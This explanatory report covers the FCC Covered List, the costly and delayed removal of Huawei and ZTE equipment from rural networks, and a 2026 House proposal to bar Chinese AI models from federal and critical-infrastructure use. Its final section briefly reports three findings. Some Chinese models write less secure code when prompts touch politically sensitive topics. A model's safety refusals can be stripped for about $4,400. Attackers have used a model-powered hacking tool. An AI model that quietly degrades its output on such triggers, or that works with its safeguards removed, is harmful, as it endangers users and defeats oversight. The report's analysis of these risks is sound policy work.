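# The FCC Covered List and the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment as a precedent for excluding Chinese AI models

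## How the 2020 law and the Covered List work

In 2020 the United States adopted a law to remove equipment made by the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE from the country's smaller telephone and broadband networks. The removal cost far more than Congress first provided and was unfinished in mid-2026. Members of Congress now cite it as a reason to keep Chinese AI models out of government work and critical systems before the models spread further. They are mostly concerned about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, alter and run on their own computers.

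President Trump signed the *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019*, or Secure Networks Act, in March 2020. It directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadband and radio services, to publish what is now called the Covered List, a list of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. It also directed the FCC to reimburse smaller carriers for replacing such equipment, under what the industry calls the rip-and-replace program. The list has since grown well beyond the networks that Congress had in mind. By late 2026 it kept most new foreign-made drones and home routers off the American market, including those of American companies that manufacture abroad.

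### Huawei, ZTE and the rural carriers

Huawei and ZTE are the two largest makers of telecommunications equipment in China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New FCC Rules Ban Authorizations for Equipment Posing National Security Risks* (2023). They sell the base stations, switches and other equipment that carriers use to run mobile and broadband networks. A supplier may be able to monitor the traffic that passes through its equipment or shut the equipment down remotely, and American officials feared that the Chinese government could force the two companies to do either.

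The House Intelligence Committee gave the best-known early warning about Huawei and ZTE in October 2012, after an investigation of about a year. In nonbinding recommendations, it advised the government to keep both companies' equipment out of its sensitive systems and urged private network operators to find other suppliers.

The big carriers mostly avoided Huawei and ZTE, but many small rural ones bought their equipment. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2021), which put most of the Secure Networks Act into practice, cites a House report's explanation that smaller providers with limited resources may have bought the equipment because it was cheaper, because they did not know of the risks, or both. The Universal Service Fund, which the FCC oversees, subsidizes telephone and broadband service in rural and other high-cost areas, and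 for years its recipients could spend the subsidy on Huawei equipment. In November 2019, in an earlier order of the same title, the FCC barred them from using the fund to buy from companies it judged a threat, and it provisionally named Huawei and ZTE. It made both designations final on June 30, 2020, more than seven years after the committee's warning.

Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 had meanwhile restricted federal agencies from buying systems that use equipment from five Chinese companies (Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua) and from contracting with firms that use it. That provision did not bind rural carriers without federal contracts, and the Secure Networks Act was aimed at the equipment in their networks.

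### From a determination to a listing

The FCC cannot put anything on the Covered List on its own initiative. It needs a national security determination, a finding of unacceptable risk from an authorized body outside the commission, and Congress recognized four sources for one:

1. an interagency body of the executive branch with national security expertise, such as the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which deals with supply-chain risks in government purchasing;
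2. the Department of Commerce, acting under a 2019 executive order on the technology supply chain;
3. Congress itself, through the definition of covered equipment in Section 889;
4. an "appropriate national security agency".

In the 2020 law, "appropriate national security agency" covers the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the National Security Agency and the FBI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026).

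Once a determination exists, the FCC has almost no discretion, because the statute provides that it "shall place" the equipment on the list. The equipment must also be capable of routing or exposing user data, of letting someone disrupt a network remotely, or of "otherwise posing an unacceptable risk" to national security. The third alternative repeats the finding that the outside body has already made, so the FCC has taken the view that it will automatically include any specific product that one of the listed agencies finds to be an unacceptable risk. Likewise, if the outside body reverses its determination, the FCC must remove the entry unless another determination still supports it.

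So the FCC weighs neither the evidence for a threat nor the cost of acting on it. *Tip of the Spear*, an analysis by lawyers at Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), reports that the FCC has usually updated the list one business day after the determination. Challenging an entry takes longer. An FCC bureau makes the updates on the commission's behalf, and the FCC has argued in litigation that a company must ask the full commission to review the bureau's action before it can go to court.

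### Subsidies, authorizations and removal

Three consequences have become attached to the list at different times, and they reach different people.

Under the original restriction, starting 60 days after equipment is listed, no one may use an FCC-administered subsidy for network investment to buy, rent or lease it. A subsidized carrier that already owns listed equipment also cannot use the subsidy to maintain it, though it can still spend its own money. Providers of advanced communications service, subsidized or not, must also tell the FCC each year whether they have obtained listed equipment.

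The second consequence, which came later and has a much larger effect, is that the FCC no longer approves new equipment on the Covered List. Nearly every electronic product emits some radio energy, so the FCC's rules require an equipment authorization before a company can import, market or sell it in the United States. Products that transmit on purpose, such as phones and Bluetooth devices, need certification, for which an outside body reviews test data. For products with no transmitter, such as microwave ovens, the manufacturer or importer can usually declare conformity itself. The system exists to prevent interference, but in the Secure Equipment Act of 2021 Congress used it for another purpose, directing the FCC to stop approving equipment on the Covered List. The FCC adopted rules to do this in November 2022. Companies named on the list also lost the option of self-declaration, even for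 products that the list does not cover. As the Congressional Research Service noted, the FCC did not revoke any authorization that it had already given. Shops could therefore go on importing and selling Huawei's old models, although Huawei could not bring a new one to market.

Removal is a separate matter. A listing does not oblige anyone to take equipment out of a network. Two groups of carriers had to do so, and in both cases the obligation came with federal money:

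- **Recipients of rip-and-replace money.** Under section 4 of the Secure Networks Act, a carrier that accepts reimbursement must permanently remove the covered equipment in its network, dispose of it, and buy no more of it even with private funds. It has one year from the date on which the FCC distributes the money, subject to six-month extensions.
- **Eligible telecommunications carriers that receive Universal Service Fund support.** "Eligible" is the legal status that a carrier needs in order to draw that support. Their duty comes from an FCC rule, section 54.11 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which the commission adopted in December 2020. Each carrier must certify, before it receives support, that it uses no covered equipment.

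The second duty covers a carrier's whole network, including places where the carrier receives no support, and applies whether or not the carrier is reimbursed. A carrier may not resell or donate what it removes. The FCC made the duty conditional on Congress funding the reimbursement program, which Congress did within weeks. The duty does not cover carriers' affiliates and subsidiaries. The FCC also exempted schools, libraries and rural health care providers that draw on the fund, unless they chose to join the program. Some of their representatives had asked for a removal duty because they worried about the equipment in their own networks. The FCC answered that the administrative burden would outweigh the gain in security, and that it did not want to impose a duty without the money to meet it.

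A carrier that took neither kind of funding could therefore keep its Huawei equipment. The duty to remove equipment also does not expand when the FCC adds to the Covered List. The amended section 54.11 (reproduced in FindLaw, 2025) limits the duty to listed equipment that also falls under the FCC's 2019 order and the June 2020 designations, which means equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The rule does not require carriers to remove other equipment, such as Hikvision cameras or foreign-made routers.

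### From named companies to product categories

The first Covered List, which the FCC published on March 12, 2021, held the five companies of Section 889. For the next four years the list grew slowly, and every new entry named a particular company. Since December 2025 most of the growth has come from entries that describe a type of product and the place where it was made. The FCC (2026) gave these entries and dates in the version of August 20, 2026:

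| Date added | Equipment or services | How the entry identifies them |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2021 | Telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE; video and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua for security-related uses | By company |
| March 25, 2022 | Kaspersky security products; services of China Mobile and China Telecom | By company |
| September 20, 2022 | Services of Pacific Networks, ComNet and China Unicom | By company |
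| July 23, 2024 | Kaspersky cybersecurity and antivirus software | By company |
| December 22, 2025 | Foreign-produced drones and their critical components; equipment from the drone makers DJI and Autel | By place of production, and by company |
| March 23, 2026 | Foreign-produced consumer routers | By place of production |
| July 7, 2026 | International services of Digitalsystem Technology | By company |
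| July 28, 2026 | Foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices | By place of production |

The entries for Kaspersky, a Russian company, show that the list can include software as well as hardware, which matters for whether it could ever include an AI model.

The drone entry set the pattern for later ones. A White House-convened interagency body issued the determination on December 21, 2025, and the FCC acted the next day. Mayer Brown observed that the agencies and officials on that body have not been made public. The determination did not mention "foreign adversaries" or "countries of concern", and it covered drones from an American company's factory in Europe as well as those from Shenzhen. It also relied on the argument that American drone makers could not meet wartime demand if they depended on foreign components.

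For routers, the argument was closer to the original purpose of the law. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the determination cited the Volt, Flax and Salt Typhoon hacking campaigns, in which attackers used weaknesses in consumer routers. The router entry covers devices that customers can install themselves, mainly for home use. Inverters convert the direct current from a solar panel or battery into the alternating current of the grid, and the concern was that a foreign firm could switch off large numbers of connected inverters at once. "Advanced robotic devices" are mobile, networked robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and can navigate at least partly on their own. The definition excludes cars, drones, medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

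The FCC soon had to narrow broad entries. Within about two weeks of listing drones, it exempted those that the Department of War had already vetted and those that count as domestic products under federal purchasing rules. In June 2026 it also removed toy drones from the list. The original inverter entry lasted just over three weeks. On August 19 the Department of War told the FCC to limit it to inverters that work in parallel with the utility grid and that contain, or can accept, a component for remote communication. The department reasoned that an inverter with no connection to the grid can cause only local problems.

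The department also exempted foreign-produced inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit, reasoning that Congress and the president had already chosen to treat them as domestic. The exemption is somewhat related to security, since products made with material assistance from certain prohibited foreign entities are ineligible for the credit. But it does not seem to be a finding about how easily someone could hack the device.

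### Conditional approval and devices already in use

A producer in one of the new categories can ask for a conditional approval, which exempts a particular product or class of products from the list. The Department of War decides on robots, and either it or the Department of Homeland Security can decide on drones, routers and inverters. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes what a router maker must submit: its corporate structure and every owner of 5% or more, a detailed bill of materials with the origin of components and firmware, and a plan with dates and investments for moving manufacturing to the United States. An approval lasts up to 18 months. The FCC has announced that the Department of War granted some for routers. Because the application must include a relocation plan, the review covers more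 than security, and a company with a safe product but no wish to manufacture it in the United States has a weak application.

The FCC (2026) said in its fact sheet on robots and inverters that the listing does not affect devices people have already bought, that retailers may keep importing and selling models it had previously authorized, and that the listing does not apply to federal agencies' purchases. The FCC also waived its rules on product changes so that manufacturers could send protective software updates to robots and inverters authorized before the listing.

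For older entries on the list, the FCC has begun to withdraw the allowance for existing models. In October 2025 it adopted a procedure for banning the import and sale of models it had approved before they were listed (FCC, 2025). On June 26, 2026, it used the procedure against equipment added to the list in 2024 or earlier, including equipment from Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision. This closed the gap in the 2022 rules for imports and sales, but firms that already operate the equipment do not have to replace it, as FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington think tank that supports the restrictions and wants them to go further. The June ban did not cover previously approved drones or routers, although in July the FCC proposed a similar step for some drones.

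The ban also did not originally cover components, so a camera from an unlisted company could contain a Huawei chip and still win approval. The October 2025 rules addressed only modular transmitters, which are ready-made radio units that manufacturers build into their products. A further rule, in force since October 13, 2026, extends the ban to any "logic-bearing" component, such as a processor chip, from a company named on the list, if that company could not itself have obtained authorization for the finished product. The list's entries for foreign-made routers and inverters name no company, so making those products abroad does not by itself bring a company's parts under the rule.

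The FCC issued its first two refusals on October 22, blocking a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera with chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary that advertises built-in detection of human faces (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). Manufacturers may find the rule hard to follow because it also covers subsidiaries, and there is no central list of all the companies whose components are prohibited, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* of October 27. At that date, there were still four categories of foreign-produced equipment on the Covered List: drones, consumer routers, inverters and robots. Goel and colleagues expect more, and cite a Reuters report that the government was considering adding optical transceivers, which data centers use to send signals over fiber.

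### The dispute over the wider list

The FCC gives two reasons for the July 2026 entries, both from the underlying determinations. The first is that dependence on foreign producers creates a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the American economy. This reason would apply to almost any important import, whether from an ally or a rival. The second is that foreign governments could use connected devices to spy on Americans or sabotage critical infrastructure, which resembles the original case against Huawei.

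The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, objects to that breadth. CCIA (2026) estimates that the year's Covered List actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, and about $7.7 billion if the FCC also adopts the rules it has proposed. Both figures are forecasts from an interested party, published by the association's research arm just before the association submitted its comments to the FCC. The FCC's fact sheet gives no cost estimate, and the Secure Networks Act did not require one. CCIA accepts that the FCC has a role in national security and asks it to concentrate on foreign adversaries.

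China's commerce ministry makes nearly the opposite complaint. Xinhua's *China says U.S. FCC's "Covered List" expansion discriminates against Chinese products* (2026) reported that on July 30, two days after the FCC listed inverters and robots, a ministry spokesperson said the decision discriminated against Chinese companies and stretched the concept of national security too far, and threatened countermeasures. The charge of discrimination is weak on paper, since the entries apply to every foreign country, but it is stronger in practice. Morrison Foerster describes the restrictions as formally neutral between countries but widely understood to target Chinese technology.

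## The removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment: cost, funding and delay

Carriers have so far received much less than the $4.98 billion the government had made available for rip-and-replace by 2025. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, less than Congress initially appropriated.

### The estimate and the shortfall

In its November 2019 order, the FCC required eligible telecommunications carriers and their affiliates and subsidiaries to report any Huawei or ZTE equipment and estimate the cost of replacing it. In September 2020 the FCC used these estimates to produce the first total, about $1.8 billion. Congress appropriated $1.9 billion that December, which appeared to be enough to cover the cost.

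Applicants then asked for $5.6 billion, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC approves more 'rip-and-replace' extensions due to supply chain*. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), the agency accepted $4.98 billion of this as reasonable, which left a shortfall of $3.08 billion. Part of the difference between the survey and the applications probably comes from who answered the survey. The program also admitted organizations other than ordinary rural carriers, including school districts, a university and Gogo, which provides internet service on aircraft. The applications were more rigorous than the survey, since applicants had to use prices from an FCC catalog or document their own. But they were still estimates, and most of the work had yet to begin.

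The FCC funded the smaller applicants first. Each Priority 1 recipient, which had two million or fewer customers when it applied, received 39.5% of its approved costs. Level 3, a large network operator, received nothing. ($1.9 billion is about 38% of $4.98 billion, and the smaller recipients presumably got slightly more because Level 3 got none.) This percentage did not depend on where a Priority 1 recipient's equipment was or whose traffic it carried.

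In July 2022 the FCC allocated Priority 1 carriers 39.5% of their approved costs. A carrier with $10 million in approved costs was allocated $3.95 million and had to find the other $6.05 million itself or wait for Congress to provide more. It could claim up to $3.95 million by submitting invoices for costs it had reasonably incurred. By taking part, it had agreed to remove all of its Huawei and ZTE equipment despite the partial funding. If it broke the program's rules and did not correct the violation, it would have to repay everything it had received.

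Many carriers started work anyway but did not get far. Wireless Estimator's *Telecoms get rip and replace extension* describes two of them in 2023. The Rural Wireless Association, a trade group, had told the FCC that Pine Belt was $5 million over budget with only 15% of the job done. Viaero Wireless, a Colorado carrier, asked for six more months because it had "no assurances of additional funding from Congress". In a 2024 order, the FCC acknowledged that a lack of money could force carriers to revise their plans in ways that delayed the work.

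### The loan and the auction

Congress closed the funding gap in a defense authorization act that became law on December 23, 2024. The act allowed the FCC to borrow up to $3.08 billion from the Treasury, rather than appropriating more money, and to repay the loan by auctioning radio spectrum.

The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) recounts how two companies backed by the satellite television firm DISH won more than 700 licenses for this spectrum in a 2015 auction and claimed a discount meant for very small businesses. The FCC refused the discount because it found that DISH controlled both companies, and they defaulted on 197 of the licenses. Litigation lasted until 2023, and by then the FCC's general authority to hold auctions had lapsed. The 2024 law restored that authority for this one band.

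The FCC borrowed the full $3.08 billion in March 2025, before the auction. On April 15 it raised the allocation of each Priority 1 recipient to 100% of its original approved costs, except for those that had already finished without using all of their first allocation. The carrier in the example could now claim another $6.05 million. But the FCC based the new allocation on the original estimate. If the carrier's costs had since risen by 10%, to $11 million, it would still be $1 million short unless the FCC gave it more, perhaps from money that other recipients had left unclaimed.

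The auction ended on June 23, 2026, with seven bidders winning 200 licenses for a net total of $3,572,347,950, according to the FCC's *Auction of Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Licenses Closes* (2026). On September 4, the FCC (2026) announced that it had repaid the loan in full. The same law also let the Department of Commerce borrow up to $220 million against the auction proceeds for regional technology hubs. It reserved the first $280 million of any surplus for the hubs and let the rest go toward reducing the deficit. If Commerce borrowed the full amount, the surplus is about $272 million, all of which will go to the hubs.

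The removal still cost the public money despite the repayment, because the licenses were public property and the government could have spent the proceeds on something else. Congress was right to expect the license sales to repay the loan, though it might have been wrong if the bids had come in below $3 billion.

### The position in mid-2026

The FCC made the first payment from the new money on May 8, 2025. That payment started the act's one-year period, so active Priority 1 recipients had until May 8, 2026 to finish.

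Five weeks after that date, recipients had filed final certifications for 53 of the 126 Priority 1 applications (42%), according to the FCC's report of June 15, 2026. In a final certification, the recipient attests that it has removed, replaced and disposed of all the covered equipment it had when it applied. The FCC then checks the recipient's spending, and a contractor visits the site to confirm that the recipient has destroyed the old equipment. Only 12 applications had completed this close-out process.

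The 42% is a rough measure because applications differ in size and some carriers filed many. Viaero alone had 22, almost a third of the 73 applications without a final certification, and in the spring it asked for more time on all of them.

The money was further behind than the certifications, as this comparison with the example carrier shows:

| Stage | Whole program | Priority 1 carrier with $10 million in approved costs |
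|---|---|---|
| Cost estimates the FCC approved in 2022 | $4.98 billion | $10 million |
| Money from the first appropriation | $1.9 billion | $3.95 million |
| Money from the 2025 loan | $3.08 billion | $6.05 million |
| Claims approved for payment by May 29, 2026 | About $1.49 billion | Depends on the invoices it had submitted |

The last figure is slightly more than carriers had received, because it includes payments that the Treasury was still processing. The approved claims come to about 30% of the money available. The work could still cost close to $4.98 billion, because carriers submit many of their claims late. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026) gave carriers with the May deadline until September 5 to file their last claims, or until January 3, 2027 if they asked for an extension. Carriers with later removal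 deadlines have longer.

The loan may still have been necessary, even though claims had not yet used up the first $1.9 billion. Before April 2025 each carrier had its own funding limit, and few small companies would sign contracts to replace a whole network when they had funding for only two-fifths of it.

Level 3 is on a different schedule. In April 2025 the FCC approved the applications it had previously denied for lack of funds, and gave the company what remained of the loan, 29.79% of its approved costs. Level 3 received its first payment on May 27, 2026, so its deadline is May 27, 2027. The FCC's term "full funding" refers to the Priority 1 recipients. Level 3 now has a smaller share of its costs covered than they did in 2022.

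The FCC must report to Congress every 180 days, so the next figures are due in mid-December 2026.

### Extensions and refusals

To get one of the act's six-month extensions, a carrier must show that it cannot finish "due to no fault" of its own. The FCC gave 26 companies more time on May 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). About a month later, it gave four rural carriers three to six more months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*.

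The FCC wrote in the May order that it expected no further extensions to be necessary. This was optimistic, because Viaero had promised to remove all its Huawei equipment by the end of 2026, and a single extension from the May deadline could run only until November 8. *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (Neenan, 2026) reported on September 24 that the agency had recently granted extensions to participants.

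The FCC refused some requests. On March 31 it turned down the Waxahachie school district in Texas, which had blamed slow server deliveries and higher prices on a global shortage of computer memory in a single sentence. It also turned down WorldCell Solutions, which had mentioned "unexpected challenges" with a vendor without explaining why they were outside its control. WorldCell had also cited the second round of funding, but the FCC said new money could not by itself justify a delay. Both refusals were without prejudice, so either applicant could reapply with better evidence.

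The reimbursement rules also give carriers a financial reason to meet the deadline. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Clarifies Reimbursement Eligibility of Costs* (2026) confirmed that the program will pay for paperwork done after a carrier's removal deadline, but not for physical work. A carrier that misses its deadline without an extension must therefore pay for the remaining physical work itself.

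### Delay after full funding

Underfunding explains much, but not all, of the delay. The FCC approved the first applications in July 2022, 28 months after the act became law. Partial funding then held carriers back for another 33 months. Since April 2025, the delay has had other immediate causes.

In the latest progress reports before June 2026, about 35% of recipients reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from about 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported labor shortages (up from 9%), about 15% weather problems (up from 4%), and about 11% difficulty with permits or access to sites. These increases may overstate how much conditions had worsened. Carriers stop filing once they certify that they have finished, so the later figures leave out many of those whose work went smoothly. Carriers that wanted an extension also had good reason to mention every obstacle.

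The extension requests describe specific problems. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for its last three towers, and every other supplier it approached offered a later date. Viaero could not get enough power distribution units, which it said were in heavy demand because of data centers and other AI infrastructure. New Wave, in central Illinois, could not find tower crews because federal broadband programs had created other work for them. Gogo was waiting for software. It cannot run its old and new air-to-ground networks at the same time, so it has to test and certify the whole replacement before switching over nationwide.

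Slow payment by the FCC does not seem to have been a major cause of the delay. In the first quarter of 2026, claims took about 14 days on average to review.

The carriers could probably have avoided some of these delays if Congress had provided the full amount in 2020. A carrier with all its money in 2022 could have ordered power equipment and hired crews before the surge in data center construction. The FCC was less sympathetic, pointing out that carriers had known about the work for almost four years and had been fully funded for one. Advantage Cellular ordered its last equipment only in November 2025, seven months after the new allocation. NfinityLink, however, had ordered its power generators more than 16 months before its request, and they still had not arrived.

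Some carriers that missed the deadline had already removed the equipment that posed the security risk. Advantage had removed all its covered equipment and needed three more items to complete the replacement. Nemont, a telephone cooperative, had also finished removal and disposal, and expected to complete its new network by November. The 42% therefore understates how much Huawei and ZTE equipment carriers had removed from American networks, although the FCC has not published a figure for the equipment itself.

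### What removal achieved

The case for removal rested more on what Huawei and ZTE could do, or what Beijing could make them do, than on anything they had been caught doing. Next TV's *House Committee Slams Chinese Telecom Companies* reported in 2012 that the House Intelligence Committee faulted both companies for not cooperating sufficiently with its investigation. Poor cooperation is a reason to distrust a supplier, but it doesn't show that the supplier spied.

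Public evidence of misuse has remained thin. Techdirt's *Congress Still Trying To Fund Plan To Rip Huawei Gear Out* (2024), a critical article, says that politicians accused Huawei of mass spying on Americans "without much in the way of public evidence". Perhaps the most serious public allegation came in 2021, when Bloomberg, citing former security officials, reported that a Huawei software update had carried malicious code into an Australian telecommunications network about a decade earlier. Huawei denied it. The American government may hold classified evidence, but the FCC's June 2026 report gave no example of misuse of the equipment that carriers were removing.

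Supporters of removal can reply that they never needed such an example. A supplier that maintains a network and sends it software updates could do nothing wrong for years and then disrupt it in a crisis. If that is the danger, carriers that have finished removing the equipment have reduced it. But it is hard to say by how much, because nobody can observe the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

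Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage campaign that came to light in 2024, was the most serious known intrusion into US telephone networks. It breached AT&T, Verizon and other large carriers, which had mostly avoided Huawei and ZTE, and no public account connects the intrusions to either firm's equipment. The attackers could still have entered these networks even if every rural carrier had finished removing its Huawei and ZTE equipment on time.

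Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked the authority of three other companies on the Covered List, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, to offer certain telecommunications services in the United States. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China concluded in *Stranger Pings* (2026) that all three still had large unregulated operations in the country. According to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026), they kept equipment, data center space and connections to other networks, and one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon servers.

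ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup* reports that the investigators used subpoenaed company records, eight sworn interviews, routing data and network scans. Beijing rejects the findings. The routing evidence is suggestive, but it does not prove that the company took part, because traffic can cross a network without the operator knowing its purpose.

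The committee's account of how the three carriers stayed is more plausible. The FCC's orders had never required them to remove equipment, leave data centers or cut private network links, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*. The rip-and-replace program did not cover them either, because it was limited to Huawei and ZTE equipment.

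## The proposal to keep Chinese AI models out of critical systems

On November 20, 2026, two Republican committee chairmen published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Andrew Garbarino chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China. They argue that these models are spreading through American business much as Huawei and ZTE equipment spread through rural networks. They want the government to bar the models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

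### The argument from Huawei and ZTE

In their foreword, the chairmen describe the telecom story as a sequence that has begun again. A foreign product arrives that works well enough, at a price American competitors cannot match. Someone gives an early warning, as the House Intelligence Committee did in 2012, but customers buy the product anyway because it solves a real problem for them. The government acts only once the product is deep inside American networks, when removing it takes years and the public has to pay. The chairmen put the cost for Huawei and ZTE at $5 billion, which is about what the government made available but much more than carriers have received so far.

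They say the Chinese drone maker DJI followed a similar course. Its cheap drones had reached police departments, farms and power companies before the FCC acted in December 2025. In each case, they write, "the warning came early. The response came far too late." The drone example matches the Huawei and ZTE case only partly, because the FCC's listing did not require anyone to give up a drone already in use, so it created no comparable replacement bill.

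The chairmen believe that Chinese AI models are already widely used but that the government still has time to avoid "another costly rip and replace effort". Part of their evidence is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year from the leading repository of open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This is a weak measure of American dependence, because people never use many of the models they download, and many of the downloads presumably come from outside the United States. The chairmen concede that use is hard to track, since anyone can download a model without dealing with its developer. Their evidence from individual companies is more informative.

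### Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

The committees announced their investigation on April 29, 2026, in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They began with Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding platform Cursor. Airbnb had drawn attention in October 2025, when its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company was "relying a lot" on a Chinese model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the committees asked both companies which Chinese models they used, why they had chosen them and what contact they'd had with the developers.

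They added DoorDash in July. The chairmen acknowledged in their letter to the company that firms may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheaper and easier to customize (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff. The committees also received classified briefings and consulted developers of frontier AI models, some of which compete with the Chinese companies.

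Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, for customer support and runs them on servers in the United States. One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

DoorDash's use was more scattered. The company told the committees that its engineers had tried, or at least downloaded, models from six or more Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny, it had put 25 families of Chinese models to "non-trivial" use, which the company defined as costing $5,000 or more to run. At that minimum, all 25 would have cost $125,000, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size. The company estimated that it could need six months to replace one model in a larger system, but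 said it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model in its product Cursor, on a base model from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Of the three cases, this one best supports the chairmen's claim that Chinese models are hard to track, because a customer could not have guessed Composer 2's origin from its name.

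Money leaves little trace either. Airbnb and DoorDash both said that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one.

Bot Mutiny's writer read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no accusation in them that any of the three companies had broken a law. Such an accusation would have been hard to support, since no federal law generally barred private companies from using Chinese open-weight models commercially. The committees described the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive."

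### The risks the chairmen describe

The committees accept that running a Chinese model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of it sending Americans' data to China, the most familiar worry about Chinese software. Their case against a company like Airbnb therefore has to rest mainly on other grounds.

One argument for the proposal is that the developers are exposed to pressure from Beijing. In the April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) pointed out that Chinese law compels companies to give public security authorities "technical support and assistance" on request. This argument closely resembles the case against Huawei, which also rested on what the Chinese government could make a supplier do.

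Another concern is that a model may behave badly without the user noticing. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The April letter cites such research on DeepSeek by the security firm CrowdStrike. This evidence is directly relevant to exclusion because hosting the model in the United States would not remove the flaw. But it covers particular models and prompts, and it does not show that anyone introduced the flaw deliberately.

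The chairmen also worry about dependence. They write that leading Chinese developers operate at heavy losses with state support, and that new licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company can generally keep running a model it has already downloaded, so any pressure would mostly affect those that want newer versions.

Some of the most alarming material in the report concerns attackers' use of Chinese models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the newest model from Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was more capable at cyber operations than any other open-weight model yet released. For an estimated $4,400, someone could reduce the share of harmful requests the model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. The chairmen also describe attacks on South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which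 the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. These are good reasons to strengthen cyber defenses but weaker reasons to stop Airbnb from using Qwen, since attackers could download the same models whatever Airbnb did.

The committees found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other Chinese models, including some from the same model families that large American companies use. This shows that the Chinese military finds the models useful, but not that they are unsafe for anyone else.

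Finally, the chairmen accuse Chinese developers of building their models partly by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three American security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had distilled American models on an industrial scale, probably with their government's knowledge. If that is right, American companies are losing customers to products built partly on their own work. This complaint is mainly commercial, but distillation also helps to explain how the Chinese models became so good at such a low price.

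### The recommendations and their telecom counterparts

The chairmen make 12 recommendations under five headings: an American alternative, knowledge of what is running, threat information and defenses, penalties for illicit extraction, and durable rules with allies. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, names the main recommendations that bear on exclusion. None of the headings suggests a general ban, and neither Smalley nor IANS nor Bot Mutiny describes one among the recommendations, so Airbnb could apparently keep using Qwen for ordinary customer support.

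The chairmen would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver process. This follows the procurement ban in Section 889 more closely than the Secure Networks Act, because the government would be setting conditions for its own suppliers.

The proposed bar on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure is closer to the Secure Networks Act, because it would reach private operators that do no work for the government. But carriers had to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment as a condition of receiving federal money. A power company may receive none, so a bar on its use of a Chinese model would need another legal basis, perhaps an order from its regulator. The bar's reach would also depend heavily on which functions counted as high-risk.

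**A standard for model origin and an AI bill of materials.** The bill of materials would list the models and other components in a product and where they came from, and the standard would presumably set out how to describe a model's origin. A business buying Cursor could then see that its Composer 2 model began as a Moonshot model. In telecom, the FCC made carriers report their Huawei and ZTE equipment before it required them to remove it, and it now asks router makers for a bill of materials when they apply for a conditional approval. An AI bill of materials would have to reveal more than the telecom reports did, because a carrier could already find out who made its base stations by looking at them.

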